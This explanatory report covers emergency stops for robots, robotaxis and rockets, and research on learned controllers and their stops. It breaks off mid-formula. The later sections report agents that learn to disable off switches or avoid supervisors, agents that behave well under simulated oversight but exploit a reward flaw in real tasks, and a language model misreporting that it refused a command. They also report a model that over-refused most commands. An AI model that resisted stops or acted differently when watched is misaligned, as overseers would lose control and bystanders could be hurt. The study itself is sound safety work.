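On 7 September 2026, an engineer in the Chinese city of Shaoxing started a humanoid robot's program, and seconds later the robot kicked the remote control out of the engineer's hand. *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), an account of a video of the incident by the Mexican broadcaster adn Noticias, describes the engineer dodging another movement, picking up the control and backing away. Khaama Press reports that nobody was hurt and that neither the authorities nor the robot's developers had announced a cause. The robot finished with what looked like a martial arts bow, so the kicks may have been part of its routine, performed with the engineer standing too close, rather than a deliberate attack.

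A watchdog alone would not solve this problem, because a remote control lying on the floor can go on sending "keep running" messages. A control that allows movement only while someone holds down a button, like the one for the trash barrels, would stop the robot as soon as it left the operator's hand. A second person with a stop button, standing well out of the robot's reach, would also help.

### Who can stop or move a robotaxi

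Driverless taxi companies have staff who can communicate with the cars remotely, but most of these workers do not drive them. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the car sends a question when its software is unsure, and a remote agent suggests an answer that the software can reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The agents respond to requests and do not continuously monitor any car. People supervise even one reliable machine poorly, so an agent could not safely monitor 43 cars.

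Some of Waymo's US staff can remotely move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a traffic lane. As of February 2026, they had done so only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026) reports that Tesla's remote staff had crashed cars twice at low speed.

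A driverless car has to handle emergency braking itself because remote staff are too far away to do it in time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, gives Waymo's typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 for staff abroad. The delay would occur twice, once as the picture reached the remote person and once as the command returned. At 30 miles per hour, the car would travel 4 metres in the resulting 0.3 seconds for US staff and nearly 7 in the 0.5 seconds for staff abroad, in addition to the distance it covered while the person reacted.

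The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. The software's ability to reject advice is useful but not a dependable check on the agent. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

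Passengers have less control. A Waymo rider can ask the car to pull over, but the car first looks for a suitable place, so the request works more like ending a trip early than like an emergency stop. Riders can also call support.

Police and firefighters can disengage a Waymo's driving system and move the car by hand. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that Waymo told reporters responders had asked for this ability and that the company wants to limit its use. Otherwise, responders have to reach Waymo's staff. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation, reports that officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it contact support.

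### When many cars stop at once

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog, so some cars waited in the street for an answer.

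A company can have enough staff for a normal day and still be overwhelmed when one event affects many cars. This is a common-cause failure, because all the cars depend on the same staff. Suppose 70 staff can each answer one request a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute, and the staff can keep up. If a power cut adds another 100 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and the staff would need more than 11 minutes to clear them even if no more arrived.

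According to GSMinfo, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the calls. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports a 53-minute wait on the company's emergency line. The legal scholar who discussed the blackout on the Stanford CIS website pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

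Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in groups. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some of the human checks Waymo had added as a precaution.

In another mass halt, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the SOS button after nobody came, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave their cars. Some waited nearly two hours, according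 to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

The police blamed a "system failure" without giving details. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news portal, says that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and were designed to stop in place when that happened. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says that the service was still suspended in July. The column gives no source for its explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

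If the explanation is right, the cars stopped when they lost contact, as a factory machine with a watchdog timer would, but in a place where stopping was dangerous. A welding arm can stop wherever it is when messages cease, but a car in fast traffic needs to reach the roadside using its own sensors and computer, and a whole fleet pulling over at once needs enough space to park. Several US companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over on their own when they cannot reach remote staff in time.

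A stopped driverless car may eventually need someone to come and move it. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos for so long that some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Tow trucks had to remove some of them.

### Flight termination

Rocket engineers have spent decades developing remote stops for vehicles that cannot simply halt. If a rocket strays towards a populated area, the least harmful option is usually to end the flight early so that the debris falls on empty land or sea. Traditionally, a safety officer who is independent of the launch team follows the rocket's position and can send a coded radio command. The command goes to duplicate receivers on the rocket, which have their own batteries and do not rely on the guidance computer. They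 then shut down the engines or fire explosive charges that break open the fuel tanks.

For launches that could do the most harm, US rules require a flight termination system to have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful terminations in a row, so engineers rely mainly on redundancy, analysis and tests of individual parts.

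A false stop destroys the rocket, so losing the radio link does not usually trigger the charges immediately. But officers may have to end the flight if they can no longer tell where the rocket is going. In May 2017, safety officers lost reliable data about four minutes into the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron and ended the flight, although the rocket was flying as planned. A contractor had set up a ground receiver incorrectly, which caused the data loss.

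Many newer rockets carry a separate unit that can trigger flight termination without a radio command. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has used one since 2017. The unit compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers set before launch to determine when to end the flight. An onboard system removes the delay and the risk of a lost link, but makes the unit's sensors and preset limits critical.

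The last physical step can fail even when the decision to stop is correct. When SpaceX's Starship lost control in April 2023, its onboard system fired the destruct charges as intended, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. Similarly, a robot arm with worn brakes can keep moving after its contactors open.

Small drones often respond more gently to a lost link. Many return to their starting point, and some can cut their motors and open a parachute as a last resort. Robotaxis could likewise use onboard systems to respond to a lost link. The human part of flight termination would be harder to copy, because a safety officer concentrates on one rocket for a few minutes, while Waymo's agents serve thousands of cars around the clock.

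### The stop as a target

An attacker may try to block a stop or trigger one. A watchdog protects against blocked stops but makes it easy to trigger unwanted ones. A radio jammer that drowns out the "keep running" messages stops every machine in range, and authentication does not help because the attacker does not need to forge anything. In a factory this mostly means lost production, but cars that stop in their lanes on a motorway could cause crashes.

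In August 2023, someone halted about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the three tones that activate their emergency brakes. The signal had no authentication, so railway staff could stop nearby trains quickly, but so could anyone with a suitable transmitter. Authentication would have prevented this attack, but it would have required giving keys to everyone who might legitimately need to stop a train.

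The attacker could stop only trains within the transmitter's range, but a command from a company's servers isn't limited by distance. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Senator Markey warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas support centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That overstates what Waymo's agents can do, since they can only advise the cars. But anyone able to order the whole fleet to park could cause the kind of disruption seen in Wuhan without steering the cars.

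A company can reduce this risk by making it easy to stop one car and harder to stop the whole fleet. It could require two people to approve a fleet-wide command, apply it one district at a time and have the cars pull over instead of stopping in their lanes. Officials would also need a fast, verified way to request such a stop. GSMinfo reports that during the San Francisco blackout, the mayor could not reach Waymo at first and finally wrote to its co-chief executive to demand that the service stop. An informal message like that is slow for a real official and might be easy for an impostor to imitate.

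If someone has to visit each stopped car before it can move again, an attacker cannot restart it remotely, and the visitor can check that nobody is in the way. But even a brief attack could then block streets for hours. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University cited by GSMinfo, says resolving one stalled robotaxi takes about 20 minutes on average. At that rate, ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars.

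## What changes when a learned model drives the machine

A contactor cuts a motor's power the same way whether a written program or a neural network controls the motor, so replacing the program with a learned model does not make the stop less reliable. But it can change how often people need the stop and how easily they recognise that they need it. It may also let people stop the machine through the model, by telling or training it to hold still.

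### A controller without a known failure rate

A safety calculation for a chemical plant starts with how often the ordinary controls let something go wrong. Engineers can estimate this from years of plant records, but nobody has comparable records for a learned controller.

Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly report how often a robot completes its task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six VLAs in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. The models completed between 75.5 and 96 percent of their assigned tasks. These percentages don't show whether a failure was a clumsy grasp or a blow that would injure someone, and they apply only to that kitchen.

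Establishing a dangerous failure rate by testing alone would take a very long time. PL d, the grade of many protective stops, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a learned controller meets that limit, a company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or four months of continuous work by 1,000 robots. The count would have to start again after each retraining, because retraining could change the model's behaviour.

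Ding and colleagues faced a similar gap with their humanoid, which used a laser sensor to stop for nearby obstacles. They left this function out of their safety argument because nobody had shown that it was reliable or independent, and relied instead on the light curtain outside the robot.

### Unfamiliar instructions

A conventional robot that receives an empty command normally does nothing. Jang and colleagues gave their six VLAs an empty instruction in 200 starting positions each, and the arm moved every time. Five of the models went on to complete an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 percent of the trials.

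The researchers also gave two of the models impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot carried out some other task, rather than none, in 61 percent of trials with one model and 73 percent with the other. When the instruction named a feasible task, the robot did it at least 92 percent of the time with both models.

The cause is probably the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. In a workplace, a speech recogniser that drops a command or picks up a nearby conversation could produce the same kind of input.

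An ordinary program can block the robot's movements whenever there is no command. This works if an operator types or confirms every command, but it does not help when the robot receives a command that makes no sense.

### Movements that are hard to predict

A worker beside a conventional welding arm learns its path within a few cycles and may notice when it strays, but a learned controller can take a different path each time. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, a robot given no instruction often chose a different task when only the model's random numbers changed. The task chosen most often also differed between models, so a software update could make a worker's experience with the old model misleading.

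More varied normal movement lowers d′, the signal detection measure of how different dangerous and safe movements look. In the earlier example with one dangerous movement in 10,000, a worker who weighed the consequences perfectly missed 23 percent of the dangerous ones at a d′ of 3. If d′ fell to 2, the same worker would miss 56 percent.

*CALM* (2026) reports that people stopped an approaching humanoid at different distances depending on how it was holding its arms. If a robot keeps changing its posture, people may therefore stop it too early in one posture and too late in another.

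### More frequent demands

Safety engineers usually design rarely needed trips on the assumption of one demand every 10 to 10,000 years (*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, 2015). A learned controller that often misjudges its surroundings could need stopping far more often. How this affects accidents depends on whether the weak point is the hardware or a person.

For the hardware to cause an accident, a part has to fail and a demand then has to arrive before the next test finds the fault. If λ is the number of dangerous failures a year, δ the number of demands a year and τ the time between tests in years, the number of accidents a year is about:

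λ × (1 − (1 − e^(−δ × τ)) ÷ (δ × τ))

When demands are rare, the accident rate is close to the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. When demands are frequent, nearly every hardware failure leads to an accident, but the accident rate cannot exceed the hardware failure rate, λ, because staff repair the part after each accident.

A person can miss any demand, whether or not they caught the last one, so accidents from missed demands keep growing in proportion to the number of demands. The table uses a person who misses one demand in ten and the shutdown valve from the earlier example, which fails dangerously about once in 57 years and is tested every year.

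| Demands | Accidents from hardware faults | Accidents from missed demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,180 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 1 a year | 1 in 155 years | 1 in 10 years |
| 1 a month | 1 in 62 years | 1.2 a year |
| 1 a week | 1 in 58 years | 5.2 a year |

Demands are 520 times as frequent in the last row as in the first. Accidents from hardware faults become only 20 times as frequent, while accidents from missed demands rise from 0.01 to 5.2 a year. If the Siemens emergency stop circuit replaced the valve, hardware accidents would level off at about one every 15,500 years, and practically all the risk would come from the person missing demands.

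Simply multiplying the valve's PFD by 52 demands a year would predict a hardware accident about every two years, which is far too many. This is one reason engineers use PFD only up to one demand a year and PFH above that, a boundary set out in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025). The low-demand scale therefore assumes that the machine and its ordinary controls fail dangerously no more than once a year, as *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out. A controller that needed stopping every week would break that assumption.

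The weekly rate is only an illustration, and many missed demands would end in a broken cup rather than an injury. Weekly practice might also keep the person more alert, but even someone who missed one demand in 100 would miss one about every two years. An automatic interlock that handled 99 percent of the demands would help more. The person who misses one in ten of the remaining demands would then miss one about every 19 years, provided that frequent trips did not lead workers to bypass the interlock.

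### Telling the model to stop

Telling a learned controller not to move is a simple safeguard, but it can fail. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction to six models. None of them stayed still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. When the same sentence was put in front of a proper instruction, one model's success rate fell from 75.5 to 1 percent.

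Training worked better, but only partly. The researchers retrained one model three times with examples in which a blank or meaningless instruction called for no movement. The retrained versions no longer completed tasks after such instructions, but in two of the three the arm often drifted 5 centimetres or more. They had apparently learned to recognise meaningless instructions, but not to tell whether a task was possible. When the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three versions still completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of trials.

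A check outside the model did better in most cases. It compared the model's first planned movements with those the model would plan for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. With five of the six models, this kept the arm still in at least 96 percent of trials with blank or meaningless instructions. With the sixth, the check let the arm move in 34 percent of trials with the instruction "xxx" and wrongly blocked 22 percent of proper instructions.

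A spoken "stop" can work if developers train for it. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of a model on a humanoid robot, so that one could listen while the other controlled the arms. They trained the model on recorded tasks with the word "Stop!" inserted at random moments. When the listening copy recognised the word, it output a marker, and ordinary software then ended the movement. This worked in all 30 trials, whereas the model had never responded correctly before the training. The result is encouraging, but 30 trials are few, and a system that missed one spoken stop in 20 would still pass them all about a fifth of the time.

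Language models that plan a robot's tasks have a further problem with speed. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four models written safety rules for a humanoid. For example, the robot had to stop if a person came within half a metre and keep to 30 percent speed if someone was within 1 metre. They then gave each model 500 text commands with simulated sensor readings, and repeated the test with a shortened record of the conversation.

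| Model | Violations with full record | Violations with shortened record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

In one case, GPT-4o-mini generated a reply that it had rejected a command while sending the robot forward at 50 percent speed, with a person 0.6 metres away. Gemini sometimes got stuck calling the stop function in a loop, which left the robot unresponsive. A larger Qwen model avoided violations in a later simulation, but did so by refusing 62 percent of all commands.

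These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably break fewer rules, but the delay may be harder to remove. The three cloud models typically took between 3.7 and 5.9 seconds to process a command. The fastest local one took 1.26 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 2 metres. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed limits on speed and distance should be enforced by simple, predictable monitors, which a language model cannot delay.

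### Stopping a task partway through

A robot that declines to start a forbidden task may still finish it if the task is already under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation. They let an unmodified VLA model begin a task, then handed control to a version trained not to do it. The handover came either just after the gripper started to close or about halfway from there to the end of the task.

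One version had learned to return the arm to its home position instead of doing the forbidden task. It never turned on a stove when it controlled the robot from the start, but when it took over partway, it did so in 97.5 percent of early handovers and all of the later ones. It never finished a different task, placing a wine bottle on a rack, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have given it a perfect score, even though 65 percent of the later handovers ended with a drop or a fall.

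Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to which moments of the task the training covered. When they taught a model to hold still only before the gripper closed, it reliably avoided starting the task but completed it in nearly every trial after a handover. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task cut completions to 0.6 percent. The models that kept going had not been trained to stop at that point, and nothing suggests that they were resisting a stop.

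The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), therefore uses examples from every stage of the forbidden task. Each example keeps the camera images and the instruction but replaces the original movement with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The model learns these examples together with normal demonstrations of the permitted tasks, and training minimises the sum of two errors:

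total error = error on holding still + error on permitted tasks

Without the second term, the model stopped doing the forbidden task but could no longer do any of the permitted ones. With both terms, it completed the forbidden tasks after 1.3 percent of handovers, compared with 99.7 percent for the original model, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. It still succeeded at about 93 to 97 percent of the permitted tasks.

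Although the average was low, the model still finished one task, moving a bowl to a plate, after 27.5 percent of the later handovers. When the researchers doubled the observation time for this group of tasks, completions rose further because the robot gradually lost its hold on the bowl.

Liu and colleagues tested only one type of VLA, and only tasks in which holding still was safe. They checked this beforehand with a scripted hold, a fixed command that keeps the arm in place. Objects drifted an average of 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres under the scripted hold, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 under the trained model. For an emergency stop on these tasks, a command from outside the model would therefore work at least as well. SAFI is more useful for preventing a particular task that developers have ruled out in advance, but it does not give a bystander a way to stop a task they did not rule out.

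### When a camera fails

A learned controller may keep a machine running after a camera fails, unlike a fail-safe circuit, which stops the machine if a wire breaks. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied two VLAs when a camera image either went black or froze. The table shows the simulation results for the model π0.5 when the robot's wrist camera failed at the start of a task.

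| Outcome | Working camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved other objects | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Pressed with sustained high force | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

High force here means more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. A frozen image is probably worse because it looks normal. For about the first 20 steps, the robot moved almost exactly as it would have with a working camera. Its movements then diverged as the image became more out of date, perhaps because the model kept correcting for an error that never shrank in the frozen image.

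Black images could also make the robot drop an object it was already holding. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, the other model, GR00T, dropped the object in 6.7 percent of trials. A version that did not receive the robot's joint positions dropped it in 42.7 percent.

The researchers also ran π0.5 on a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. With the main camera's image blacked out, it succeeded in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine it touched something it should not have. Training the model on black images improved its success in some conditions but increased unwanted contact in others.

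*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that lost its main camera view partway through a task. A second model predicted what the camera would have shown, and the robot put a cube in a drawer and closed it. This helps the robot finish a job, but a predicted image would not show a person who walked up after the camera failed.

A small program outside the model could catch many of these faults by checking that each image is new and not black, and could trigger a protective stop if either check fails. The designer would still have to choose a stop that keeps the gripper closed. An obstruction in front of a working camera would be harder to detect.

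### Google DeepMind's position

Google DeepMind presents stopping for people as an ability of its Gemini Robotics models, but not as a certified safeguard. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks and passes the movements to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear.

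An automatic restart can injure someone, as in OSHA's example of the worker who cleaned a sensor. This could happen, for instance, if the model classifies the area as clear when a person has only stepped behind a shelf.

Google DeepMind's safety page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, calls the feature ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card for the newer model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells customers not to use the robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

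That restriction is hard to reconcile with a humanoid working near people, unless other equipment makes a malfunction harmless. The model card for a smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends several layers of protection: a reasoning model to check whether a task makes sense, conventional controllers to handle balance, force and collisions, and safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. The company leaves customers to provide those mechanisms.

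### Guardrails outside the model

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for safeguards that are separate from the model. Training can improve a model's usual behaviour, but without a separate safeguard, nothing stops the mistakes it still makes from reaching the motors. Serious accidents are also rare in training data, so models get little practice with the most dangerous situations.

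One proposed design adds two checks that the model cannot bypass. A decision gate examines each plan and can reject it or prompt a person for clarification. An action gate then checks every movement command just before it reaches the motors and can slow, change or block it. Engineers can test and update each gate without retraining the model.

The main objection to relying on simple sensors is that they miss many dangers. A light curtain can detect a hand, but it cannot detect that a robot is about to pass someone a knife blade first. A learned model may be able to. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* tests whether models can spot physical risks in images and videos and intervene. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model was given a video of a child near an electrical outlet and identified both the risk of a shock and the last moment at which someone could step in.

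Kim and colleagues accept this objection, so their guardrails can also include learned models. They describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. In their design, a learned monitor recognises the danger, and the action gate increases the pan's minimum distance from the child from the usual 0.3 metres to 1 metre while the robot puts it down somewhere else.

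A learned monitor may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, because developers often train both on similar data. The two would then fail together far more often than if their errors were independent, as with other common-cause failures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call for ways to measure it.

A learned monitor poses less risk if it can only trigger additional stops, as with the cameras around NVIDIA's forklift. That would be enough in the case of the badly held knife, but the robot with the hot pan has to keep moving to be safe. The monitor would have to overrule a stop there, and nobody has established how often such a monitor fails.

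### Harms that a stop cannot prevent

An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger in time to act. A robot that smoothly does a task nobody requested may appear to be working normally. Other mistakes are invisible, such as leaving a bolt slightly loose or putting a heavy box on a shelf that will give way a week later.

Suppose a robot tightens 2,000 bolts a day and leaves one in 1,000 too loose. An inspector who tests 20 bolts a day has about a 2 percent daily chance of finding a loose one, so finding the first would take about 50 days on average. By then the robot would have left about 100 loose bolts. Pressing the emergency stop would prevent more, but someone would still have to find the bolts already left loose. A separate sensor that measured the tightness of every bolt would reveal the fault on the first day.

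Damage can also build up while every reading stays within its limits. A model that runs a chemical plant might save energy by keeping a pipe slightly hotter than the designers expected, which could make the pipe corrode faster over several years. No reading would trip the interlock, and shutting the plant down would not restore the metal. Regular inspections and a limit on how long the model may hold unusual settings would protect the pipe better than a stop button.

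## How a learning or planning controller may treat its own stop

The models in the previous section that failed to hold still had mostly seen too few suitable examples, but a controller that has learned its task well may also interfere with its own stop, even if it has no fear of a shutdown. A robot trained on records of its work may learn to avoid whatever tends to precede a stop, because those records include the stops. A system that plans towards a goal may treat a stop as an obstacle even without such training, because a machine without power cannot finish its task.

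### How stops can distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for a trip to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

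A robot could learn to avoid people in the same way. Suppose one supervisor stops a robot ten times a shift and a less careful colleague stops it once. If the robot can distinguish them on camera, its training data will link the careful supervisor with lost reward, and it may learn to work elsewhere when that supervisor is around.

A controller that stays unchanged after installation cannot learn from being stopped. The problem of learning from stops returns if developers train the next version on records from the robots at work.

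### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. During an interruption the robot follows a different policy, π_INT, such as standing still. If I is the strength of the signal to interrupt, from 0 to 1, and θ limits how often that signal takes effect, the robot's actual behaviour is:

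actual policy = θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

A learning method is safely interruptible if π still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task as θ rises towards 1. This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the robot does during them. The warehouse robot would keep choosing to go outside, no matter how often someone had carried it back in.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action and adjust the estimate after every step. They differ in the target they adjust it towards. Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards:

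Q-learning target = r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = r + γ × value of the next action the robot actually took

Suppose γ is 0.9 and each trip counts separately. Going outside earns 0, carrying a box once there earns 1, and standing still during a shutdown earns 0. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it uses the value of the best next action, carrying a box, even when a person prevents it. Sarsa averages over what happened, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside to sort.

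Orseau and Armstrong's correction, Safe-Sarsa, replaces the action that the interruption forced on the robot with one drawn from the robot's own policy. They also proved that safe interruptibility, in a slightly weaker sense, is possible for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. Great learning ability alone therefore does not make a machine resist interruptions.

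The result for Q-learning depends on how the software records a stop. If it records that the robot stood still, the estimate stays at 0.9. But a hardware stop can cut the motors while the software records only the command it sent. The log then shows "carry box" followed by no reward, as if the job itself had failed, and Q-learning also arrives at 0.45. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips to avoid this is likely to introduce its own bias.

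The proof also assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. If people always stop the robot at the same point, it never learns what comes next, so the theory allows some interruptions to have no effect early in training. An emergency stop has to work every time, so the proof does not directly cover it. With such a stop, the robot would probably learn less about the situations where people always stop it.

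### Which methods learn to disable the switch

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learning methods in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random.

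| Learning method | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa using the robot's intended next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa using the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They therefore favour a policy that disables its stop switch if doing so raises that total.

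The simulated agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, which made their later actions random. Their training methods ignored every change to their actions, whether it came from a supervisor or from damage. A robot trained this way might accept stops but fail to protect its own motors. Designers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by recording damage as an event in the robot's surroundings and a stop as a change to its action.

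Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor who checked the agent in simulation and stopped it in the real task if it had exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor stopped it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its fault is visible.

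### Training on stops deliberately

Developers often want a robot to learn from its stops. *LaND* (2020) describes a pavement robot that learned to predict and avoid the actions that would make its human monitor take over. It handled parked bicycles, dense foliage and sun glare better than robots trained by other methods. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalizes the driving software at the moment a person intervenes, so that it avoids that situation in future.

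Training a controller to avoid stops works if avoiding them requires doing the job well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. A welding arm trained the same way might learn never to approach the opening where workers load parts.

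Their remedy adds a penalty for departing from the controller's earlier behaviour:

total penalty = rate of stops + ω × departure from the earlier controller

The weight ω sets how much the earlier behaviour counts. With this penalty the spacecraft learned to land. The remedy works only if the earlier controller has already learned something useful about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started with one trained only on the stops, the success rate stayed at about 50 percent.

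Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors, and real ones are less consistent. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52 to 70 percent of cases, and the supervisors tended to step in when progress stalled. If people also stopped a robot when progress stalled, it would learn to appear to be making progress as well as to be safe.

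### The off-switch game

A planning system can have a reason to avoid a stop before anyone has stopped it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot with three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

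Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows the actual value, but the robot has only these probabilities.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once. The button is useful to the robot because a press gives it information about what the human wants. If presses came at random, like power cuts, waiting could never be better than both other options.

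The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes or the robot is more confident. In the last column below, the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot benefits from waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60 percent confident should wait only if the human errs less than 40 percent of the time. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs, and does worse on average if the human sometimes does.

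Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

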